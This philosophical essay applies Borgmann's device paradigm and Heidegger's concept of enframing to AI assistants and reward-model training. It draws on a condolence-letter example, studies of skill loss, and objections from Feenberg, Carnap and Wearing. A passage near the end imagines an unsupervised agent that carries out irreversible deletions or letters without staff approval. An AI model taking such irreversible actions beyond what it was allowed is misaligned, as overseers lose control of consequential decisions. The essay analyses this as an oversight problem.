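In *The Difference Between Things and Devices*, a chapter of *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984), Borgmann describes how people in Montana kept warm a hundred years earlier. They had to fell trees, split and stack the logs, and light the stove every morning. Some rooms stayed cold, and the stove could set the house on fire. Central heating makes warmth available, by which Borgmann means instantaneous, ubiquitous, safe and easy.

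A device, in Borgmann's sense, delivers a good while requiring little effort, skill or attention from its user. He calls the good, which is what the device is there for, the commodity, and whatever produces it the machinery, such as the boiler and pipes of a heating system. Engineers can change the machinery completely without changing the commodity. For example, a quartz watch and a spring-driven watch both tell the time. As devices improve, the machinery tends to shrink or disappear from view.

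The stove was a thing rather than a device, because its warmth came with a pattern of family life in which everyone had a job and gathered in one room. Borgmann calls such things focal, after the Latin word for a hearth. A focal practice is the regular, skilled activity that sustains a focal thing, such as cooking for a family dinner. The device paradigm is the pattern in which devices displace focal things and practices throughout people's lives.

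According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Borgmann distinguished bad burdens, such as dying of cholera, from good ones, such as the effort of preparing a meal with friends. He thought technology had begun by removing bad burdens and had moved on to good ones, but he did not want to abolish central heating.

Borgmann's complaint is more specific than Heidegger's. Heidegger described enframing as a way in which everything shows up, whereas Borgmann asked what happened to a particular household when the boiler arrived. In a note to the chapter, Borgmann remarks that Heidegger never pointed out how devices split means from ends. Borgmann also thought people could do something about it, for example by moving the television out of the living room. Dreyfus and Spinosa (1997), in *Highway bridges and feasts*, argue that Heidegger was more accommodating in one respect, because he thought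 people could affirm technological things alongside simple ones like footbridges and family meals. Borgmann's claims are easier to check than Heidegger's, because an observer can record who carries the firewood but can't see whether a forest has become standing reserve.

### Assistants as devices

In *Degenerative AI*, Brake calls AI "the quintessential device". Borgmann had already noticed in 1984 that people were calling computers "friendly". He took this as a sign of how wide the gap had become between a function anyone could use and machinery almost nobody understood. Chatbots widen that gap, because anyone can talk to one, but even its developers find the workings of the underlying network hard to inspect.

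The usual training method also fits Borgmann's distinction closely. A reward model scores only the commodity, here the finished letter, so two identical letters get the same score even if the user struggled over one for an evening and received the other in seconds.

What people lose depends on the task. When Maria's assistant plans her weekends, the commodity is a good plan, but she no longer makes the phone calls in which she might have learned that Tom's father was ill. An assistant that orders printer ink takes away nothing worth keeping. If it also orders vegetables that she used to buy at a farmers' market, she may lose touch with the people who grow them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses such a market to show that Borgmann did not object to buying and selling as such, because the vegetables sold there keep their connection with a place and with the people who grew them.

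An assistant that keeps people company provides somebody's presence as a commodity. Borgmann pointed out that even a lord with a house full of servants was never relieved of every burden, because he had to reckon with their moods and illnesses. Friends have moods too, but a companion chatbot need not, which makes it more convenient than a friend and gives its user less practice at being a friend to someone else.

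*A Typology of Human-Technology Relations* applies Borgmann's terms to AI and argues that "device" describes a relation rather than a type of machine. For a mechanic who has restored an old car and knows how each part works, the car is closer to a musical instrument, while most drivers just want the speed. The same language model could therefore be a device for one user and an instrument for another.

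### A letter of condolence

Suppose Ruth's colleague Daniel has lost his father after several hard months, and she wants to send him a good condolence letter. She gives an AI assistant three facts, and in ten seconds it produces a letter as tactful as any she could have written. Writing it herself might have taken an evening.

| Part of the evening | With the assistant |
|---|---|
| Finding words that comfort Daniel | Delivered, perhaps in better words than hers |
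| Remembering his father, whom she met twice | Happens only if the assistant asks |
| Ringing a friend to find out how he died | Unnecessary, since the letter reads well without it |
| Deciding whether to mention the last months | She approves a decision instead of working one out |
| Getting better at such letters | Mostly lost |
| Giving Daniel something that took her an evening | Lost, though he may believe he has it |

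Only the first row describes the commodity. The other rows resemble what Borgmann found in the memoir of George Sturt, the last in a line of English wheelwrights. Sturt had to fit each wagon to the soil of a farm, the slope of a hill and the temper of a customer, so he came to know the neighbourhood. After he brought in machines, he found the work "less interesting to the workman, although far more sure in its results". Ruth's letter is also surer in its results, but she knows no more about Daniel than she did before.

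*A Typology of Human-Technology Relations* raises a similar concern about apology emails. It argues that when an AI writes one, the technology stands in for the person who ought to be present. It treats writing as a focal practice because finding the words makes people attend to what they are writing about. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) places typing somewhere between a focal practice and a device, since it still demanded something of the writer, and describes AI-mediated writing as the final stage of a change in computer writing that began before assistants arrived.

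The table overstates the loss for some people. If Ruth would have sent nothing because she never knows what to say, the assistant replaces only silence, and Daniel's reply may start a conversation they would not have had. If she has two hundred identical thank-you notes to write for a charity, the assistant spares her an evening of mostly tedious work. Borgmann's complaint is about what a device displaces, so whether it applies depends partly on what the person would have done without the assistant.

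This complaint also differs from complaints about deskilling, dependence and loss of autonomy. Ruth would be deskilled if she got worse at writing letters, dependent if she couldn't manage without the assistant, and less autonomous if it made her decisions for her. But suppose she writes speeches for a living and stays in practice, could easily write the letter herself, freely chose to use the assistant, and checked every line. The complaint would still apply, because she did not spend the evening thinking about Daniel's father.

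### What the experiments measure

Most of the available evidence is about skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers complete two tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could ask GPT-4o for help, including the full solution. InfoQ (2026) reports that this group averaged 50% on a quiz taken afterwards without AI, while the others averaged 67%. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks. Anthropic presents this as a safety question as well as a learning one, because people will need such skills to catch AI systems' errors.

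Quiz scores seemed to depend a great deal on how people used the assistant. The four who had it write everything averaged 39%. The seven who asked it only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%. Two had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood, and they averaged 86%. The groups were tiny and people chose how to use the assistant, so the differences may partly reflect who was keen to learn.

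Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran larger experiments, with 1,222 people in total, in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In the first, participants worked through twelve fraction problems, some with GPT-5 in a sidebar and some without. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. Participants who had used the AI solved 57% of these and skipped 20%, while the others solved 74% and skipped 11%. But the researchers had excluded people who did badly on the first twelve problems, and the AI could have helped weaker participants avoid exclusion. A second experiment addressed this by testing everyone beforehand. The gap in correct answers shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in skipping (10% against 7%) was no longer significant.

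The best-known evidence that working professionals may lose skill after using AI is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. Four Polish centres had introduced AI to help doctors spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors working without AI found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4% of 648 procedures in the three months after. The Hospitalist adds that the fall was larger at centres that had started with higher rates. The study was not randomised, so a change in the patients might explain some of the fall, and the review found no other direct evidence of doctors losing skill in this way.

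Results in schools are mixed. Schwartz's *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Education Week, 2026) reports on a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. The review itself, Stanford SCALE's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), warns against generalising to American schools, where only five of the new studies of students took place. More favourable summaries deserve some suspicion. Barshay's *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (2026) describes an audit that found serious flaws in meta-analyses of AI in education, all of which had reported positive results.

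These results would be worrying even without Borgmann's theory, and some of them hardly bear on his claim. A patient needs the doctor to find the adenoma, whether or not the doctor feels engaged while looking. If the AI improved detection and never failed, the doctors' loss of unaided skill would matter much less. Ruth, by contrast, would still have missed out on an evening of working on the letter even if her assistant never failed.

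Some details of the programming trial fit Borgmann's account more closely. Shen and Tamkin found from screen recordings that the AI reduced the time people spent actively coding, and that people without it ran into more errors and worked through them. Both groups said they enjoyed the tasks. This is roughly what Borgmann would have expected, since the work got done and people were content, but one group was less involved in doing it. A developer who measured only satisfaction might have missed that difference. However, a paid exercise with a Python library is a weak example of a focal practice.

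The fraction experiments relate to a virtue Borgmann later called fortitude, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains as persevering when something easier is available. Skipping a problem is a reasonable measure of giving up, but the second experiment leaves doubt about whether AI increased skipping overall. The increase appeared mainly among people who had used AI to get answers.

In the second experiment by Liu and colleagues, 61% of participants with access to the AI said they had mainly used it to get answers directly, 27% said they had asked for hints or clarification, and 12% said they had not used it. They were delegating fraction problems, which is very different from delegating a decision about their own lives. The experiments on ethical advice by Meincke and colleagues come closer to that, though participants did not have to act on the advice. Those who could judge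 the advice as a finished product cared less about having a human adviser, as Borgmann would have predicted.

None of these studies tracked how people used the time an assistant saved them, which would be a more direct test. If Ruth spends her free evening at dinner with friends, the assistant has made room for a focal practice. Borgmann expected people to spend most of this time consuming other commodities. Researchers could check this by giving people an assistant for a few months and asking them to keep diaries.

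### Nostalgia and the chores

The most common objection is that Borgmann romanticised the past. In his account of the stove, the mother builds the fire, the children fill the firebox and the father cuts the wood. He says approvingly that these tasks "defined their place in the household", though a daughter might have wanted a different place. He admits that people often found the work burdensome, but he does not ask whether the burden was fairly shared.

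Several critics, including Pieter Tijmes and Peter-Paul Verbeek, add that people tended fires because they would otherwise have frozen. A campfire is enjoyable now partly because nobody depends on it. If they are right, central heating let people choose whether to light a fire, and assistants might let people choose whether to write their own letters. Others point out that many people have no time for focal practices. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes one critic who thought that only the "heroic or saintly" could live as Borgmann recommended.

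This objection is strong against the stove as a model for family life. It is weaker against the letter, because Ruth's evening of writing requires no labour from anyone else and Daniel's grief gives her a reason to do it. But if Ruth writes every card and letter for her household, the assistant may be relieving her of work that her husband should have shared. A defender of Borgmann could answer that the husband should write some of them.

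### Using AI as a focal practice

Critics have also argued that people can engage deeply with devices. Verbeek distinguishes the effort a task requires from the meaning it has for the person doing it. A CD player removes the effort of playing an instrument, but someone can still listen with complete attention. *A Typology of Human-Technology Relations* presents a hypothetical case in which a parent and child make up a bedtime story with a language model every week, choosing together what happens next. That seems as good a candidate for a focal practice as reading from a book.

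Borgmann accepted much of this. He came to describe things and devices as the ends of a continuum, and he allowed that skis and bicycles can support engagement but don't guarantee it. He still held that a technology can't be judged by one good use, because it also changes what most people do. The typology essay similarly focuses on the use a technology encourages, and suggests that a language model encourages the parent to request a story and leave to do the washing-up.

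The experiments give this some support. Some people used the assistant to understand a library, and others used the same assistant to be finished with it, so the technology did not dictate the use. Most of the people doing fractions took the assistant's answers. But they were strangers paid a few dollars to work on problems they had not chosen, and a parent has much better reasons to stay in the room.

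### Can an assistant satisfy a preference for engagement?

An economist might treat Borgmann's point as one more preference that designers can include in the score. Suppose the assistant's letter would have a quality of 8 and Ruth's a quality of 6, and let w be the value she places on writing it herself. The outcome scores 8 if the assistant writes the letter and 6 + w if she does, so the assistant should leave the writing to her whenever w is greater than 2. If the reward depends only on the letter's quality, it will be higher when the assistant writes the letter, however large w is.

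The economist is right that a utility function can represent this preference, because an outcome can include how the letter came about. So engagement is a good that current rewards tend to omit, just as Maria's assistant left hours of rest out of her week. But an assistant may not be able to satisfy this preference in the way it satisfies others.

Borgmann gives the example of a runner who loves the mountain paths near her home and is offered a job elsewhere. Her new employer offers a simulator that reproduces the paths perfectly, down to the smell of the pines. He thought she would still lose something, because she could leave the simulator whenever she liked and would never have to face the weather. On his view, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, focality is not "a certain mental or emotional state" that a better device could produce. If designers estimated w by asking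 Ruth how involved she had felt, the assistant could raise her answer by letting her choose between two adjectives. They would have to measure what she did herself, which the assistant can't do for her.

People may also judge w differently at different times. At eleven at night Ruth would probably take the finished letter, but a week later, talking to Daniel, she might wish she had written it herself. Raters who compare two letters never choose between taking a letter and writing one. This suggests that assistants trained on finished outputs will take over more of such tasks than their users, looking back, would have wanted, and that collecting more comparisons of the same kind would not change this. The prediction could be false. Some people will be glad to have had the evening free, and critics who call Borgmann paternalistic think people should decide this for themselves.

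### Assistants that teach or hold back

Designers can already build assistants that do less of the user's work. In *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), an earlier edition of the Stanford review, Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues found that tutoring tools that reason step by step looked more promising than general-purpose ones that give answers. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which help from GPT-4 during maths practice left high-school students worse at working alone, and a version designed as a tutor partly reduced the harm. They conclude that AI should withhold help when a good mentor would.

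A tutor does more about deskilling than about Borgmann's complaint. If the only aim is a higher score on the next test, teaching can become another device, with competence as the commodity. Ruth needs a reason to think about Daniel's father, not a lesson in writing condolence letters. The assistant could give her one by asking what she remembers of him and waiting for the answer. REVOIR asks a question only when the answer is worth the user's trouble, so it would skip this one if it could already write a good letter. An assistant designed with Borgmann in mind would ask because remembering him is worth something to Ruth.

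Many users would find such questions infuriating, especially when they only want to cancel a subscription. One solution is to let people decide in advance. In *The education of an AI skeptic*, Deming (2026), who read more than 75 studies of AI in education, compares the student with Odysseus, who had himself tied to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. In a calm moment, Ruth could tell her assistant to handle invoices without asking and never to write to a grieving friend for her. She could still change the setting at eleven at night, but she would have to notice that she was doing it.

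## Objections to the Heideggerian reading as a whole

Researchers could test Borgmann's claims, but it is much less clear how anyone would check whether AI training is a case of enframing. Several objections to the Heideggerian reading start from this difficulty. Others concern its moral and political consequences, or its inference from a mathematical form to a way of seeing.

### Whether anything could count against it

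The complaint that nobody can test the reading has three steps:

1. A claim about training methods is informative only if some method, real or imagined, would be an exception to it.
2. Shakeri places even improved methods within enframing, because they still calculate.
3. Every method of training a model calculates, so there could be no exception.

Shakeri's treatment of temperature illustrates the problem. This setting controls how evenly a language model spreads its probability over possible next words. Suppose that at the normal temperature of 1, a model gives "sorry" a probability of 0.8 and "sad" 0.2. Raising the temperature to 2 changes these to about 0.67 and 0.33, and lowering it to 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06. Shakeri reads a very high temperature as levelling, because all words become equally likely, and a very low one as what Heidegger called idle talk, because the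 model asserts the most likely word with artificial conviction. If opposite settings both confirm the Heideggerian reading, neither is much evidence for it.

The best defense of the reading is that it is an interpretation, which no experiment can refute. Shakeri compares it to reading a novel or a painting. But critics still reject a reading of *Hamlet* if it ignores half the play or would fit any other play just as well. By that standard, Shakeri's point about squared error is a good interpretation because it identifies something specific to that loss function. The claim that every refinement remains within enframing is a poor one because it doesn't distinguish one refinement from another.

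Shakeri comes close to making a testable prediction about image generators. Mason Kamb and Surya Ganguli found that certain generators make new pictures by recombining small patches of their training images, which explains why they sometimes draw trousers with three legs. Shakeri adds that such a model has no grasp of trousers as something for a two-legged person to wear, and that more data or a larger model will not, in principle, fix this. A generator that reliably drew two legs would seem to count against that claim. But Shakeri already accepts that adding attention makes the objects more coherent, and answers that the images still correlate closely with what recombining patches would produce, so he apparently would not treat the number of legs as a test.

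### One essence for every technology

Heidegger traced all modern technology to a single essence. The philosopher Andrew Feenberg, in *From Essentialism to Constructivism*, objects that technologies differ in important ways and that people can choose between them. He thinks Heidegger's argument is so abstract that Heidegger "literally cannot discriminate between electricity and atom bombs". The philosophers of technology Don Ihde and Peter-Paul Verbeek agree. Ihde complained that Heidegger's analysis gives the same result for every technology. Verbeek objected that Heidegger looked for what makes technologies possible and so overlooked what particular ones do.

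Small differences in design can matter morally. Iain Thomson's response to Feenberg, *From the Question Concerning Technology to the Quest for a Democratic Technology* (2000), gives the example of a speed bump. A speed limit lets drivers decide whether to obey, while a speed bump forces them to slow down. Both make a street safer, but a critic who said only that both regulate traffic would miss that a driver might object to being forced.

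Feenberg also asks whether enframing is an attitude or something built into devices. If it is an attitude, people could free themselves from it without changing any devices. He thinks a generation of environmental campaigning has shown this to be false. If it is built in, Heidegger's account should give criteria for choosing better designs, such as favouring technology that does not stockpile nature's power, but it gives none. In AI, if enframing is an attitude, an engineer could escape it by thinking differently about the same reward model. If it is built into the design, an assistant that leaves Maria's two jobs unranked should count as less enframed than one that ranks them.

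Thomson defends Heidegger by arguing that "essence" here means the way things show up for people in a particular period, not a fixed nature that all technologies share. This way of showing up had a beginning and could give way to another. On this reading, Heidegger is closer to Feenberg than Feenberg admits, since both understand the essence of technology historically. This is a good answer to the objection that Heidegger made technology eternal or inescapable. But it does not help his account distinguish between designs, because two assistants released in the same week belong to the same period, even if only one of them ranks Maria's jobs.

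### Does "enframing" mean anything?

An older complaint is that Heidegger's terms have no clear meaning. The logician Rudolf Carnap (1932), in *The Elimination of Metaphysics Through Logical Analysis of Language*, argued that a word has meaning only if there is some way to tell when it applies. If someone invents the word "teavy" and insists that some things are teavy and others are not, but can't say how to tell them apart, Carnap says the word is meaningless, whatever images and feelings the speaker connects with it.

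Carnap took his main examples from a lecture Heidegger had published in 1929, which contains the sentence "The Nothing itself nothings". The sentence "Nothing is outside" denies that anything is outside, and the word "nothing" in it does not name anything. Carnap thought Heidegger had treated "nothing" as a name, like "rain", and then made up a verb for what it does.

Voltolini (2015), in *Heidegger's Logico-Semantic Strikeback*, replies that the sentence is grammatical in logic as well as in German. "The Nothing" can be short for "the thing that is identical with nothing", and a sentence about such a thing is well formed, though it could be true only if one can talk about impossible objects. Voltolini does not claim that Heidegger meant this. Kienzler, in *Carnap's Conception of Philosophy*, argues that Heidegger broke the rules of logic on purpose, so Carnap was trying to prove something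 Heidegger already accepted. That may be fair to Heidegger, but breaking a rule on purpose does not make a sentence meaningful.

Engineers should hesitate before borrowing Carnap's argument, because it also dismisses all philosophy of value as meaningless. An engineer who used it to reject "enframing" could no longer treat "it is wrong to refuse patients care because they are expensive" as a statement that could be true. Damböck (2022) argues in *Carnap and Heidegger* that both philosophers agreed that neither scientists nor philosophers can justify values.

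A more modest version of Carnap's demand is still useful. A critic who calls a reward function a case of enframing should be able to say how to tell whether it is one. One way is Plunkett's test of whether people still know a thing in any way other than as a resource. An observer could apply it to a laboratory by watching what staff do when a letter scores well but one of them finds it cold. So "enframing", unlike "teavy", has a criterion. But someone then has to check whether a given laboratory meets it, and some may not.

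### What an engineer is supposed to do

The practical objection is that developers will train AI systems on some objective no matter who objects, and that criticism is useful to them only if it recommends one course of action over another, which Heidegger's work does not do.

In his book on AI, Thomson replies that people should step back, at least briefly, from the demand to act at once, because it stops them from recognising what is happening. This is reasonable advice for a society, but it gives little help to a development team with an imminent deadline. The book also contains some evidence against the idea that whatever is possible will happen. A Chinese doctor who edited the genes of embryos that became twin girls went to prison for three years. Nineteen countries then imposed a moratorium on all embryo editing, and eleven others allow it only for purposes other than reproduction. These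 governments didn't need Heidegger to reach their decisions, but the case shows that governments can refuse a technique.

Releasement can be a practice as well as a state of mind. In his response to Feenberg, Thomson suggests that the Amish may have achieved the free relation to technology Heidegger wanted. They sometimes live with a new device for years before deciding whether it will strengthen or weaken their community. They have accepted electric barbecues and rejected cars. Some keep their mobile phones in the outhouse overnight so that calls cannot interrupt face-to-face conversations.

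The example supports Heidegger's critics in one respect. The Amish can choose between devices because they have said quite clearly that they care about solidarity, and they judge each device by it. This looks a good deal like stating a value, although they are not maximising anything. They also decide together, and Thomson concedes that Heidegger had too low an opinion of democracy to leave much room for people to control technology that way.

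Shakeri gives data scientists more specific advice, which includes treating metrics as tools rather than as the truth and choosing not to deploy some systems that would work. Shakeri also recommends cases for teaching, including the prediction of whether a prisoner will reoffend, which turns a person into an item to classify. Teachers could use that case now, so the charge that the Heideggerian reading gives people nothing to do is false.

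Shakeri's advice to treat AI as equipment is harder to follow for agents that work for days without supervision. It works well for a drafted letter, because the writer reads the draft and decides what to do with it. Shakeri would treat a false statement in the draft as a fault in an instrument, not as a lie. But a carpenter can stop noticing a hammer only because the carpenter's own hand guides every blow, whereas unsupervised agents go unnoticed because nobody is watching them.

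Suppose a charity leaves such an agent to reorganise its records and answer its post over a long weekend. The agent takes 4,000 actions, of which 40 cannot be undone, such as deleting a file or writing to a widow about her husband's bequest. Shakeri wants a person to make every irreversible decision. If the agent recognises 95% of them, it will hold 38 for the staff and carry out two on its own. The charity could use an agent trained to recognise more, but then somebody has to specify what counts as irreversible, and for whom, which is the alignment problem again. Or it could follow Shakeri's advice by not letting any unsupervised agent send or delete anything, but it would give up much of what makes the agent useful. The advice therefore still holds as a rule about what to delegate, but it does not make alignment a pseudo-problem for anyone who delegates more.

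### Calling an outcome bad

A critic of AI training presumably wants to say that some results are worse than others. Wearing argues that Heidegger's later philosophy gives up concepts people need to say this. His main evidence is a dialogue Heidegger wrote in May 1945, in which two German prisoners in a Russian camp discuss what they call the devastation. They use the word for a condition in which nothing can emerge by itself any longer, not for ruined cities. They say this condition has been eating away at the earth for centuries and that the war is only a consequence of it. They also consider whether morality is a "monstrous offspring" of evil.

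Wearing's argument can be set out as follows:

1. Heidegger places the essence of evil in the history of being, so that what people do is only a symptom of it.
2. He says that the devastation prevails even where people respect human rights and keep civil order.
3. He rejects moral judgement of the devastation on three grounds. Nobody is guilty of it, judging it cannot reduce it, and moral programmes such as welfare for all workers make it worse by hiding it behind apparent progress.
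4. An account like this does not help anyone tell persecution from the defence of human rights, and it casts suspicion on the ideas with which people normally do so.

Wearing also doubts that the devastation explains anything. If the same process lies behind both persecution and campaigns for equal rights, Heidegger should say why it sometimes leads to one and sometimes to the other, but he doesn't. A defender may answer that Heidegger was doing philosophy, not history. Wearing replies that Heidegger is competing with historians as soon as he calls the war a consequence of something. Heidegger similarly traced what Karl Marx called alienation to the "homelessness" of modern people, which leaves out working conditions and the ownership of factories, a large part of what was wrong.

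The same difficulty arises with AI. Suppose one hospital's triage system turns away expensive patients, and another's finds patients whom busy nurses have overlooked. Both systems treat the sick as cases to put in order, so both are enframing. The Heideggerian reading gives no reason to prefer the second. Wearing argues that even if the devastation is necessary for modern destruction, it may not be sufficient, and that safeguarding human rights might make destruction much less likely. Similarly, a limit on how differently a system treats two groups may prevent harm, whether or not it remains within enframing.

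The best reply begins from Wearing's concession that Heidegger's ban on judging the devastation morally does not imply a ban on judging one another. A Heideggerian can consistently hold that the first hospital wrongs its patients and that both hospitals show how the age sees things, but the first judgement then comes from ordinary morality. Shakeri seems to take this route by suggesting that justice may demand a respect for persons that nobody can trade off. This idea is close to the humanism that Heidegger's *Letter* opposed, and most of the moral judgements in Shakeri's examples depend on it.

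### Heidegger's politics

A weak form of the political objection infers from Heidegger's membership of the Nazi party that his account of technology is false. His membership is no evidence about whether a power station changes what people take a river to be. A serious form of the objection relies on what he wrote:

1. In his private notebooks, he attributed calculative thinking to Jews in particular.
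2. He also used technology to explain away what people had done.
3. Both the concept and its use in explaining harm may therefore carry his politics with them.

The evidence for the first premise came out when publication of the *Black Notebooks* began in 2014. Heffernan (2016) has no doubt that Heidegger describes the Jews as displaying "empty rationality and calculative capacity". *Anti-Semitism, Anti-Marxism, and Technophobia* reports that Peter Trawny, who edited the notebooks, concluded that Heidegger connected modern technology, calculating reason and Jews. Inwood, in *Was Heidegger a Semitic Nomad?*, adds that the calculation Heidegger considered degenerate included formal logic, statistics and cost-benefit analysis. People who train reward models use these methods.

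On the second premise, Inwood says that Heidegger blamed the murder of the Jews on technology instead of on the Germans who carried it out, and then held the Jews responsible for technology, so that the victims had destroyed themselves. Inwood notes that this overlooks the earlier killings in the East, which were not technological. In his 1949 lecture on enframing, Heidegger also said that mechanised agriculture is in essence the same as the production of corpses in gas chambers. The essay he published five years later keeps the remark about agriculture but omits the comparison. Wearing explains that "in essence the same" meant that both came from one process, not that they were equally bad, but he does not think this is much of a defence.

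Fuchs, in *Martin Heidegger's Anti-Semitism*, finds a logical link between the notebooks and the technology essay, and argues that Heideggerians should abandon Heidegger. The link is probably looser than Fuchs claims. Herbert Marcuse, a former student of Heidegger's who came from a Jewish family and fled the Nazis, broke with him permanently in 1948 over his refusal to apologize publicly. Yet Thomson points out that Marcuse's criticism of a society run by technical efficiency is remarkably similar to Heidegger's account of enframing. So people can object to the dominance of calculation without accepting the antisemitic stereotype.

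The habit of shifting blame is harder to avoid, because anyone who attributes harm to enframing can fall into it. The director of the hospital that turned away expensive patients could use Heidegger's vocabulary to say that nobody was responsible. Feenberg's insistence on specific technical choices is a useful corrective, because someone at the hospital made cost the objective and someone else approved it.

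### A number and what it stands for

The remaining objection, a mathematical one, is that a reward function, like the utility numbers that summarise a person's choices, can rank outcomes without implying anything about what they are. When a court awards £40,000 for a hand lost in a factory, the figure settles what the employer must pay, but nobody has to think that a hand is the same sort of thing as money.

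Carnap similarly came to hold that people may adopt whatever formal language suits their purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* discusses this view, his principle of tolerance. Under it, choosing a language is a practical decision and does not commit anyone to a theory of what exists. Shakeri, by contrast, finds an "ontology" implicit in squared error, though an engineer may use it only because it is easy to compute.

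A Heideggerian can answer that enframing, as in the forester's case, does not depend on anyone's opinions. Suppose a factory owner reads about the £40,000 award for a lost hand, expects one such accident during the life of a machine, and decides not to fit a £50,000 guard. The owner may sincerely believe that a hand is beyond price, but still runs the factory as though losing one simply costs £40,000.

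This reply is correct, but making it concedes the main point. The owner of another factory could use the same figure to decide how much insurance to buy, and fit the guard anyway. The two owners differ in what they do with the number, so we cannot tell from its form whether an owner treats a hand as only a cost. Shakeri claims that encoding a value turns it into a resource without considering how the encoded value is used.

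### The claim that remains

The strong claim is that specifying values is always enframing. If there is a criterion for what counts as enframing, the second factory is a counterexample, and the assistants that leave a choice open may be too. Without a criterion, the claim cannot be refuted, but it also cannot be used to distinguish one way of training a system from another. Wearing's argument and the political objection are reasons not to rely on the claim when deciding which outcomes are bad or who is to blame for them, though they do not show that it is false.

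A weaker claim is that in some organisations, once staff have put something people care about into a form a system can train on, they come to treat it only as a quantity to increase. This claim allows for differences between designs and can be false of a particular laboratory. The mathematical objection does not apply to it, because it concerns what people do with a number. Engineers can also look for evidence, such as whether a complaint about something unmeasured ever changes a release.

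People can make this claim without Heidegger. *Critical Constructivism* presents an approach that "de-ontologizes" philosophies like his, keeping their criticism of technical rationality but dropping their claims about being. Marcuse's work is another source, although he had been Heidegger's student, and Nguyen's idea of value capture depends on neither of them. These alternatives leave out Heidegger's explanation of why the same habit would appear in hospitals, factories and AI laboratories. Wearing's question applies to that explanation too, since it would have to account for why one factory owner fitted the guard and the other did not.
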